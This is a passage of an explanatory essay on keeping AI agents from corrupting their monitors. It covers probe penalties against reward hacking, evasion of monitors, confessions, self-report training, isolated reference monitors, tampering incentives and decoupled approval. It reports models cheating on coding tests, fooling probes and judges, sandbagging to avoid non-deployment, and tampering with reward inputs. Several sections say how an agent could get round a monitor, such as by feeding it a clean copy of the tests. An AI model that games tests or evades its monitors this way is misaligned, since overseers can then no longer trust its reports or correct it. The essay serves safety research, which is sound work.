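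The researchers then subtracted a penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, whenever a probe flagged a response. The model did not learn to cheat in any of three training runs, and its cheating rate after training was 0%. The probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, but it prevented cheating better than a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, under which one run in three led to cheating.

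Other parts of the experiment showed signs of evasion. In runs where cheating took hold, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy between the start and end of training. Some responses grew longer or gained misleading comments. *Steering RL Training* treats this evidence as only suggestive because very few runs failed.

A larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used the same model and trick, ran each condition ten times and trained for twice as long. Most runs still turned to cheating under simple penalties from a probe or a language-model judge. This time, simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because, unlike random ones, they follow a pattern.

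Much of the disagreement may come from the probes' training data. The first study fitted its probe to examples of the tricks it was trying to prevent, while the follow-up fitted its simple probe to other kinds of data. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to cheating from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. The model did not turn to cheating in any of the repeated runs, and its activations did not drift. The same probe also suppressed cheating in new runs that presented the problems in a different order. In those new runs, however, it scored the same text 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the trained model than for the original. A probe can therefore suppress cheating as a penalty and still become less useful as a monitor.

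Wong and colleagues also dispute the claim that penalties leave activations unchanged. In their probe runs, the model first found wording that the probe misjudged and began to cheat. Once cheating was common, its activations moved away from the probe. They drifted further when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak. When the researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them, the activations did not drift, but the model still learned to cheat through wording in some runs. Keeping gradients from passing through the probe therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep working.

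### When honest work does not pay

Nanda expects training to follow the easiest path to reward. A monitor doesn't have to be unbeatable if an honest alternative is easier to learn than beating it. The coding experiments make this measurable.

Suppose a solved problem earns *T* points and a flag costs *F*. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *s* and draws a false alarm with probability *a*, so it earns *sT* − *aF* on average. A cheat always passes but is caught with probability *c*, so it earns *T* − *cF*. Honest work pays better when

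(*c* − *a*)*F* > (1 − *s*)*T*.

The left side is the extra penalty that a cheat can expect, and the right side is what an honest agent loses by failing some of its problems. The right side grows as the problems get harder.

In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, *T* and *F* were both 3, and code that ran earned another 0.5. The model could solve about 35% of problems when cheating usually appeared. Against a monitor that was right 90% of the time, an honest attempt then earned 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 on average, and a cheat earned 0.5 + 3 − 2.7 = 0.8. If the model could solve only 20%, as at the start of training, both would earn 0.8. If it found a style of cheating that the monitor caught only 60% of the time, a cheat would earn 1.7, which is more than an honest attempt would earn even at the 35% success rate.

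A larger penalty helps only while the monitor flags cheats more often than honest work. Once evasion has brought *c* down to *a*, no penalty is large enough. Larger penalties also punish false alarms more heavily and increase what the model gains from evasion. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties failed to stop the cheating at all. Under the heaviest penalty, which doubled the weight and scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated and the model stopped giving correct answers. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that strong penalties could produce honest policies without reducing ability, but their models may have had an easier way to earn reward honestly.

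Easier problems reduced cheating, as the inequality predicts. With no monitor, the model turned to cheating in every run on the hard problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set where it started with a 49% success rate. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easier set.

At the other extreme, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for the behaviour that a probe was meant to detect, so no honest policy could have earned the reward, and the models learned to evade the probe. Developers should expect the same evasion wherever the agent can't yet do the task honestly, which includes much of the work at the edge of its abilities. Whether a probe penalty teaches the billing agent to make honest repairs or to disguise its edits may depend on whether it can fix most of the bugs it works on.

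Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign their monitors for two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the improved probe and judge both reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, a stronger judge with a lower threshold eliminated the invented facts, but the probe barely helped. It had caught 68% of such cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Across the study, no method fully removed the cheating without some loss of performance.

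### What has to stay out of training

Even with evidence that the honest route is easier, a developer still needs a way to check which route the agent took. One reply to Nanda's post argues against training on a model's internals, because developers would then have no other check to fall back on. Developers who train on behaviour can check the chain of thought, and if training makes that unreliable, they can look at the activations. If they train on the activations and the warnings stop, the obvious possibility is that the activations are now obfuscated.

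Nanda answers that internals can be probed in more than one way. If a linear probe fails, a more complex probe or one for a different concept may work. He also doubts that anyone yet has a lie detector good enough to serve as the final check, so developers may be protecting a test they can't rely on. That weakens the case for reserving internals, but it also means a developer who trains on one probe has no trustworthy second probe to verify the result.

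An agent trained against one monitor can also learn to fool similar monitors that were kept out of training. In the follow-up coding study, one judge's accuracy fell by 43% over the runs that used it as a penalty. Three other judges, which supplied no reward, lost 30% to 34% on the same runs. All four were language models reading the same answers with the same instructions, so a trick that worked on one tended to work on the rest. Kokotajlo's ban on training against anything similar would have ruled out using these three as a check.

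Nanda worries more about training against a probe that developers keep refitting than against one they freeze. A frozen probe gives the model one target to evade, and a new probe may still work afterwards. If developers replace the probe every hundred steps, training rewards the model for becoming hard to probe in general. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic refitting made little difference to how often their models ended up honest, so it may add this risk with little benefit.

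Developers also have reason to skip the check. The same critic of Nanda's position expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to cure reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily run such a test. They could run it on open models, but the result would not establish whether a company's own probe still worked after a much longer training run. For that, the company would have to set aside a monitor before training and test it on independent examples of misbehaviour.

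## The case for isolating the monitor from the rest of the agent

A monitor that a company sets aside before training is useful afterwards only if nothing has altered it. Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward doesn't guarantee that, because the monitor may still share weights or a machine with the agent. Structural isolation is meant to remove those links too.

### How a single learning signal corrupts a monitor

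In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a human brain with only one learning rule. Whenever something very bad happens, the rule edits connections throughout the brain to make it less likely in similar situations. Ned, a man with such a brain, goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less appealing to Ned, as its designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

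All three edits make the alarm less likely to go off again, and the rule does not distinguish the useful one from the other two. The coding agent's monitor is in the same position as Ned's visual system if the penalty for a flag also trains the network that produces the flag. Training can then reduce the penalty either by teaching the agent to leave the tests alone or by teaching the monitor not to recognise an edited test.

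Byrnes argues that real brains avoid this because much of the brain does not learn from the main reward signal. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by predicting its input. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem to do almost no learning. Two parts of one brain can even learn from opposite signals. A bird that sings badly needs to find practice rewarding, but the part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, so birds evolved separate signals for practicing and for controlling the song.

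*The Credit Assignment Problem*, by Abram Demski, gives a more general reason for the split. Credit assignment means turning feedback into improvements. A system that makes predictions gets a correction from every observation by comparing what it predicted with what happened. A system that acts observes how much reward followed, but not which action produced it or what another action would have produced, so it usually needs a predictor to assess whether its actions are helping. Demski calls the predicting part epistemic and the acting part instrumental, and tentatively concludes that learning agents need an "incorruptible" epistemic part to supply corrections to the instrumental one.

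The difference between the two signals is easy to work out for the billing agent. Suppose its monitor gives a probability *q* that a certain kind of edit breaks the rules, and that 30% of such edits really do (the numbers are invented). The developers train the monitor on accuracy alone, with a loss of −ln *q* when the edit broke the rules and −ln(1 − *q*) when it didn't. The expected loss is

*L*(*q*) = −0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*),

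which is lowest at *q* = 0.3, the true rate. If the agent's reward trained the monitor instead, and each edit cost the agent *q* points, the best value would be *q* = 0 however often the edits broke the rules.

An accuracy signal still depends on someone identifying which edits broke the rules. If human reviewers recognise only half of the bad edits, the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.15, and the monitor learns to miss the same bad edits the reviewers do.

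Demski is also unhappy with the two-level design. A predictor with limited computing power has to concentrate on what matters, and what matters depends on the agent's goals. But if those goals direct the predictor, they can corrupt it. Demski's example is a family of early learning programs in which small rules passed credit to each other for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful ones while contributing nothing themselves. For the billing agent, this means somebody other than the agent should decide which files the monitor examines most closely.

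Byrnes applies the same reasoning to what an AI tells people. A system too strongly motivated to invent a better solar panel may choose its words to get the panel built. Byrnes would therefore train the part that chooses words on a separate reward for clear and honest communication, but offers no specific plan.

### A report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's confessions, described earlier, put much of this idea into practice. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer, so a coding agent that edits a test to pass it keeps the reward for passing, and it earns more by admitting the edit. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

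The judge model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so an agent could still try to lie to it. Barak and colleagues expect the agent to confess honestly because that is easier. For example, if an agent has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, trying to fool the grader earns more reward on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of being believed, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time. That should be easy when the agent can point to the line it changed, because the judge only has to check one specific admission instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

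OpenAI tested this by training a model's answers and confessions against the same weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging, though a wrong word count is unusually easy to point out. A subtle design flaw in the billing software would be harder for the model to explain and for the judge to confirm.

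The judge also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved. Developers can therefore add confession training to all ordinary training tasks, which makes the model less likely to learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. Confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought before answering, so they might still work if a design change made written reasoning unreadable.

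Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of its reports were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say plainly that its misbehavior had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the trained model appeared to do worse. In this test, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but an operator who reads only that some answers were wrong may attribute the errors to a lack of skill.

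A confession also follows a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues warn that it may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of OpenAI's existing tests of monitorability, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read chains of thought. Some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions are not designed to report.

Confession training rewards answers and confessions separately, but both rewards update the same network, so training on answers can still change how the model confesses. An agent that plans ahead also has a reason not to confess if operators respond to confessions by halting runs or undoing edits, even if graders never penalize it for confessing.

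A reward for honesty can't make a model report what it doesn't know. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what language models said they would do, given only an abstract description of a situation, with what they actually did. Averaged across the tests, the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was 0.04, so the reports were almost useless as predictions. The models also understated how often they would do harm. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave raised the correlation to 0.22. But the correlation was still 0.16 when the questions were about a generic subject instead of the model itself, so much of what the models got right seems to concern AI assistants in general. Confession is an easier task, because the model is judging an answer it has just given and can still read. Developers would therefore do better to ask a coding agent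 what it did to a program's tests than to ask it beforehand what it would do.

### Training an agent to report while it acts

An agent that confesses after making an edit does so too late to prevent it. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead taught agents to call a reporting tool while covertly misbehaving. They generated runs in 45 simulated settings, where the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while completing a user's main task. They then inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each action that served the side task, and trained each model to imitate the result. About 400 pairs of contrasting runs were enough for this training.

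Lee and colleagues tested the trained agents in 15 new environments, including programming, system administration and simulated office work. They measured how often an attack succeeded without being detected.

| Model | Undetected successful attacks without a defence | With trained self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never reported themselves during harmless runs. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor, set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. Self-reporting helped most when each step looked normal on its own, as when an agent kept choosing a favoured vendor's expensive flights. The separate monitor did as well as self-reporting or better when a single action revealed the attack, such as downloading malicious software.

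Lee and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 to ignore the harmful instructions. The model then also ignored harmless instructions of the same form, and its rate of following them fell from 97% to 4%. Self-report training avoided this because it left the agent's other behaviour alone. It also generalized to a simulated company inbox, where nobody had told the agent to misbehave but it discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. Providing the reporting tool without training sometimes led to more harmful actions, perhaps because the tool's description mentioned scheming.

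The method trains the agent to report its own covert behaviour out of habit, rather than rewarding honesty or trying to give the agent better goals. It relies on the habit being hard to suppress. The habit formed in three older models, but further reinforcement learning could gradually remove it. If a report stops the run and the agent loses its reward for the task, training will favour runs without reports. Developers who want the habit to last would have to make sure that reporting never reduces the agent's reward, as in the confession design.

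### Fixed weights and separate models

Updates to an agent's weights do not change a monitor that has its own weights. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, included a fixed evaluator of this kind in his proposed design for future AI systems. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module that outputs a single number for the agent's discomfort. The module's intrinsic cost is hard-wired and cannot learn. It measures immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a violation of built-in rules of behaviour. The module also has a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent tries to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. In a slide, LeCun (2022) also calls the intrinsic cost immutable and assigns it the agent's "hard-wired drives and behaviors".

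In the billing example, the intrinsic cost might rise whenever a protected test changed, and the critic would learn which plans tend to lead to such changes. The agent could then drop those plans before acting on them. Ned's problem would not arise, because training could not stop the intrinsic cost from rising when a protected test changed.

Freezing the intrinsic cost module doesn't make its output correct. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* says the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if a hard technical problem with this module is solved. The agent's whole purpose is to keep the module's output low, so its planning will favour any situation in which the module wrongly gives a low reading. LeCun's design isolates the module's weights but still makes minimizing its output the agent's goal. An agent has less reason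 to exploit errors in a separate monitor whose output is never used as reward.

Developers can also use a separate language model as the monitor. This avoids some of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own recent output, because the monitor reads the work in a fresh conversation. But the monitor still depends on the files and messages the agent gives it, and it runs on a computer that the agent may be able to access.

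### Permissions and the machine

Half a century ago, the US Air Force faced a similar problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that existing systems could not withstand a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to subvert the controls. The systems' designers had expected only accidents. A coding agent has the same kind of access, since it runs programs on a machine that may also hold its monitor, and it can do damage without malice.

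Anderson's remedy was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks attempts by users or programs to access data. It must be tamperproof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to verify.

To make the billing agent's monitor tamperproof, the company would run it under a separate account or on another machine. The agent's account would not be allowed to stop the monitor or change its code, settings or records. To make sure the monitor always runs, the company would place the check where the operating system opens files, so that it covers the agent's editing tool and every program the agent starts.

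Making the monitor small enough to verify is harder. A rule that blocks changes to the test folder takes a few lines, and an engineer can check every case. A language model that decides whether an edit was legitimate has billions of weights, and nobody can verify it that way. The company could use a small verified program to block forbidden changes and send a complete record to the language model. This program would guarantee that the model receives the record, but not that it judges the record correctly.

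Anderson also warned that adding protections to a system after it has been designed is unlikely to make it secure. The warning applies to developers who give an agent broad access to a machine and attach a monitor later. Anderson had little confidence in teams that test a system by attacking it. If such a team finds no way in, the system's security is still unknown, and so is the security of a monitor that has survived attempts to defeat it.

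### Holtman's analysis of the compute core

Permissions limit what an agent can do to its monitor, but how hard it tries to interfere depends on what it stands to gain. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) examines this incentive in a hypothetical agent that is as capable as people at general problem solving. The agent's reward is the number of paperclips that a sensor counts. The sensor sends this number to input registers, which are small data stores in the agent's compute core (the hardware it runs on). The agent actually maximises the number in the registers, which it can raise by making paperclips or by interfering with the sensor or the core.

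Interference with the core is especially dangerous because the core also holds the safety software. The agent has no particular reason to attack that software, but is mostly indifferent to it and may destroy it while trying to reach the registers. A monitor is therefore safer if it is far from anything the agent has a reason to change.

Holtman first limits what tampering can earn. Without a limit, a 1% chance of writing an astronomically large number into the registers is worth more than any amount of honest production. Holtman caps the reward at each step at *M*, a high estimate of what the agent could produce honestly, such as 5,000 paperclips. With γ again discounting later rewards, the most that tampering can ever earn is

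*B* = *M* + γ*M* + γ²*M* + … = *M*/(1 − γ).

Holtman then surrounds the core and the paperclip sensor with alarms similar to burglar alarms. The agent receives a penalty of β*B* for each step on which an alarm detects something. If tampering sets off an alarm with probability *p*, the agent gains at most *B* and loses at least *p*β*B* on average, so tampering is a net loss when β is greater than 1/*p*. An agent that expects to avoid the alarms 99% of the time has *p* = 0.01, so any β above 100 is enough to deter it, and Holtman uses 200.

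A very large penalty for breaching the protected zones gives the agent a reason to divert resources from paperclips to defences around those zones, and these defences could endanger innocent bystanders. The agent also weighs the penalty using its own predictions, so it may still damage its core if it wrongly believes an action is harmless.

Even a perfectly protected core leaves a gap, because the agent can build a second, more capable agent to get more paperclips. The second agent probably wouldn't have safety mechanisms, since they don't produce paperclips. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved. Coding agents already start helper agents in ordinary work, so a company that restricts the main agent's permissions should apply the same restrictions to the helpers.

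### What a monitor loses by moving outside

Isolation usually reduces what a monitor can observe. Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum described this trade-off in 2003 for software that detects intruders. A detector on the computer it protects can inspect running programs and open files, but an intruder who takes over the computer can also attack the detector. A detector elsewhere on the network is harder to attack but can inspect only the traffic that passes it.

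Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed a middle course called virtual-machine introspection. The protected computer runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and the detector runs outside it. The detector can read the virtual machine's entire memory, but programs inside the virtual machine have no ordinary way to change the detector. However, the detector receives raw memory and has to work out which parts represent files or running programs.

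The same choice applies to an AI agent's monitor.

| Position of the monitor | What it can observe | How the agent can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's network, as with confessions | Activations, reasoning and actions | Through shared weights and context |
| A separate model on the agent's machine | Written reasoning, actions and files | Through files and settings, unless permissions prevent it |
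| A probe on the developer's servers | Activations | Through the activations it reads |
| A check on requests to outside services | Only those requests | Through the content of the requests |

The probe is the closest match to virtual-machine introspection. A coding agent often runs its commands on one machine while the developer's servers compute its activations on another, so the agent has no ordinary access to the probe that reads them. Like the detector outside the virtual machine, the probe receives raw numbers that someone must learn to interpret, and training can change what those numbers mean.

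It is still uncertain how much a monitor gains from being inside the agent. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on the activations it had while writing its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, but they haven't yet measured how much this improves confessions. Lee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of a gain. Their self-reporting agents outperformed outside monitors, even when the monitors could read the agents' private reasoning or had been trained on the same runs. The agents may have had information that the written record lacked. But in most of these tests, the agent had also read an instruction to misbehave, and part of its advantage may come from that.

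### When a frozen monitor falls behind

A common objection to isolation is that the agent keeps changing while the monitor is frozen. After enough training, the agent may behave in ways the monitor has never encountered. The agent's activations can also drift from those a probe was fitted to, even when no probe is part of the reward.

Freezing a monitor also preserves its mistakes. In Byrnes's human example, a walker knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe but turns back because the brainstem keeps triggering alarm, and no argument can retrain it. Similarly, if a coding agent's frozen monitor flags routine test maintenance as cheating, it will keep stopping honest work until someone outside the agent corrects it.

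The objection that an isolated monitor becomes outdated applies mainly to monitors that interpret text or activations. A program that compares the test files with the original copies works just as well after a million training steps as before the first. For probes, the frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used prevents drift, but it limits the probe to information in the agent's text.

Developers can keep updating an isolated monitor, as long as the agent has no control over the updates. Demski's epistemic part learns all the time, but from its own errors. Similarly, developers could retrain the billing agent's monitor between training runs on edits that human reviewers have checked. They would need examples of the agent's newest kinds of misbehaviour, which an outdated monitor won't flag. Random inspections and hidden tests could supply some of these examples, because neither relies on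 the monitor's flags.

Developers could also replace the old monitor with a newer, more capable model. But Lee and colleagues note that monitors as capable as the agent are rarely used in wide deployment because of their cost. And when the agent is the developer's best model, the developer has no stronger model to monitor it.

Confessions don't use separate weights for the monitor, so the model that confesses is always as capable as the model that acts. Barak and colleagues hope to increase confession training in step with the rest of reinforcement learning. A developer therefore has to decide whether a monitor that falls behind a particular agent is more dangerous than one that changes with it.

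Critics also object that isolation sets the designers against the agent, because the agent keeps whatever reason it had to interfere with the monitor. Byrnes doesn't think any such barrier could realistically hold against a superintelligent adversary. But making the monitor harder to corrupt would give developers more time to instil good motives before the agent can defeat it.

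## The case for removing the agent's incentive to interfere

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to keep working indefinitely as the agent gets better at finding ways around it. They would instead choose the agent's objective so that interfering with the monitor does not help achieve it. The agent might still be able to disable its monitor, but it would have no more reason to do so than to delete a file irrelevant to its task. Researchers call this property indifference.

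On one definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Restricting the agent's permissions and running the monitor on a separate machine take away the ability to cause the event. A well-chosen objective removes the increase in reward, so the protection doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

### Tracing an incentive along arrows

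A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Because effects travel only along arrows, influencing some quantity *X* can be an instrumental goal only if a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) runs from a decision through *X* to a reward.

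Suppose a flag from the billing agent's monitor pauses the run. The diagram then contains the path

command → monitor's settings → verdict → pause → tests passed → reward,

so the agent may have a reason to change the settings. If the verdict goes only to a log that people read after the agent has received its reward, the arrow from the verdict to the pause disappears, and the path disappears with it. It comes back by a longer route if people use the log to retrain the agent and the agent cares about its reward in later runs. Everitt and colleagues analyse reward functions and not monitors, so this application of their rule is an inference from their work, as are the later ones to the billing agent.

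Under this rule, a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity can affect another, and in a particular case the effect may be zero. The monitor's settings could lie on a path to reward and still give the agent no reason to change them, for example because the monitor never flags anything the agent would do anyway. A diagram can also mislead if the designer leaves out an arrow, perhaps by forgetting that the agent can start a helper program with access to the monitor's settings.

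### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. Two other squares hold the values themselves, and stepping on one of them flips it.

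A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will actually receive, so it sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from its moves through the θ values to its later rewards.

One way to cut that path is current-reward-function optimization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. At each step *k*, the agent predicts the future states *S* that a plan would produce, and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. It replaces the standard sum

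*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

with

*R*(*S*ₖ₊₁; θₖ) + *R*(*S*ₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

Suppose θ_rock is currently +1 and θ_diamond is −1, and the agent considers flipping θ_diamond to +1 and then delivering one rock and one diamond. Under the standard sum, each step with both in the goal area earns 2. Under the current reward function, each such step earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is less than the 1 for delivering the rock alone, so the agent has no incentive to flip θ_diamond.

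A later change to the reward function can still matter, because it changes what the agent will do afterwards. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its present reward function, so that its future actions serve its present aims. In the grid world, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans as though it will always follow today's reward function, even if that function changes. Changing θ then has no effect on the future that the agent predicts, so the agent does not expect to gain reward by influencing θ. This agent walks past the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

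The result depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world but not itself. The first assumption fails if, for instance, other parties can inspect the agent's reward function and cooperate only if they like it. The agent would then have a reason to change the function to gain their cooperation.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest that ordinary learning algorithms may differ in whether they give an agent a reason to resist correction. Q-learning estimates what an action is worth if the agent acts optimally afterwards, so it may ignore later changes to the agent's behaviour. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so some variants may take those changes into account. A developer could therefore create this incentive just by choosing one standard algorithm over another.

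### The same move applied to a monitor

Suppose the agent gets 10 points for passing the billing tests and loses 8 for a flag, and an honest repair succeeds half the time (the numbers are invented). An honest repair is then worth 5 points on average. The agent considers deleting the monitor's rule about tests and then editing a test. If it counts the flags it will actually receive, this plan is worth 10 points, because the altered monitor won't flag the edit. If it applies the current monitor to the predicted outcome, the plan is worth 10 − 8 = 2 points, which is less than the honest repair.

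An edit disguised well enough to get past the current monitor still scores 10. Scoring plans with the current monitor therefore removes the agent's incentive to disable or rewrite it, but not to game it. The method also requires an agent that predicts outcomes and scores them before acting. A language model trained with rewards given after it acts may have no separate scoring step where a developer could insert the current monitor.

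If the monitor pauses runs and supplies no reward, the second version of the design is more useful. A coding agent built this way plans as though no pause will ever come, so it has no reason to prevent one. It also has no reason to keep the monitor working, so it might delete the monitor's settings while clearing disk space, or drop the monitor when it rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between their two versions depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or lets the user change it.

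### Tampering with what the reward function reads

An agent can also leave its reward function alone and falsify the function's inputs. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent and its reward function see only four squares at a time, and the agent can paste fake diamonds onto this view. It gets the most reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

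Scoring the future with today's reward function doesn't prevent this, because today's function would also give a high score to tomorrow's faked view. The billing agent could likewise give its monitor a clean copy of the test folder while editing the real one. The monitor's code and settings would be intact, and its verdict about the copy would be correct.

In the grid world, an agent that fakes its view makes navigation harder for itself, because it needs the same view to find its way around. Everitt and colleagues point out that this drawback disappears when the agent and its reward function use different observations. This complicates the case for isolation. A monitor with a separate record of the run is harder for the agent to reach, but an agent that does reach it can corrupt the record without losing information it needs.

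One proposed remedy is to reward the agent according to its whole history of actions and observations, including the step where it taped pictures to the lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function could reward the agent only for following that policy. In their example, it would reward one step up, one step right and then stopping. They concede that this is impractical, because a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A monitor that reads the full transcript has a similar advantage over one that sees only the final files, provided it recognises the tampering.

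In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. For example, an agent rewarded for diamonds might put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera. To predict what it will see once the pictures are gone, it has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward based on those beliefs gives the agent nothing for the pictures.

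A reward function that depends on the agent's beliefs still has to read them correctly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. Further training can change an agent's representation in this way without the agent planning it.

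The nearest existing counterpart is a probe that reads the agent's activations. An agent that shows its monitor a false copy of the tests may still represent the real ones there, because it needs them to plan its next edit. But Taufeeque and colleagues measured drift in the representations of models trained without any probe penalty, and that kind of drift would make the probe unreliable.

### Separating the action from its score

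The designs so far are for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) modifies ordinary reinforcement learning instead. Its agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because the score already covers those consequences, the agent can be myopic, choosing the best-scoring action at each step without looking ahead. It has no reason to spend several steps getting into a position to tamper, but it can still learn to tamper if a single action raises its own score.

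Decoupled approval addresses this remaining problem. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and the score changes only the probability of the scored action. If the agent corrupts the scoring system, the inflated score goes to an action that was drawn independently of the one that caused the corruption.

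Suppose the billing agent can either repair the software, which deserves a score of 1, or corrupt the scoring program, which deserves 0. Corrupting the program adds 5 points to whatever score it records at that step, and the agent currently does this 10% of the time. With ordinary training, a repair scores 1 and corruption scores 5, so training makes corruption more frequent. With decoupling, the extra 5 points are added in 10% of steps regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring. A repair then scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 on average and corruption scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the repair keeps the 1-point advantage it deserves.

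The general proof is short. Let δ(*k*) be the deserved score of the scored action *k*, *p*(*k*) the probability of that action under the policy, and *c* the distortion caused by the action the agent carried out. Writing E for an average, the expected policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇ln *p*(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇ln *p*(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇ln *p*(*k*)].

The last term splits into a product because the two actions are independent. Its second factor is Σ *p*(*k*) ∇ln *p*(*k*) = Σ ∇*p*(*k*), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The distortion therefore does not change the average update, even if the supervisor cannot recognise tampering.

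The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only the scores for actions like themselves. In the example, suppose corruption adds 5 points only when the supervisor is scoring corruption. If the agent corrupts the program in a fraction *q* of steps, corruption then scores 5*q* on average, which is more than the 1 point for a repair once *q* is above 20%. The agent would therefore learn to stop corrupting the program if it started below that rate, but to do it more often if it started above. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions as long as the agent seldom takes them.

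### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can change the score by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
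|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval by Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval by Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval by policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval by policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with true rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with unalterable rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidental bumps. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

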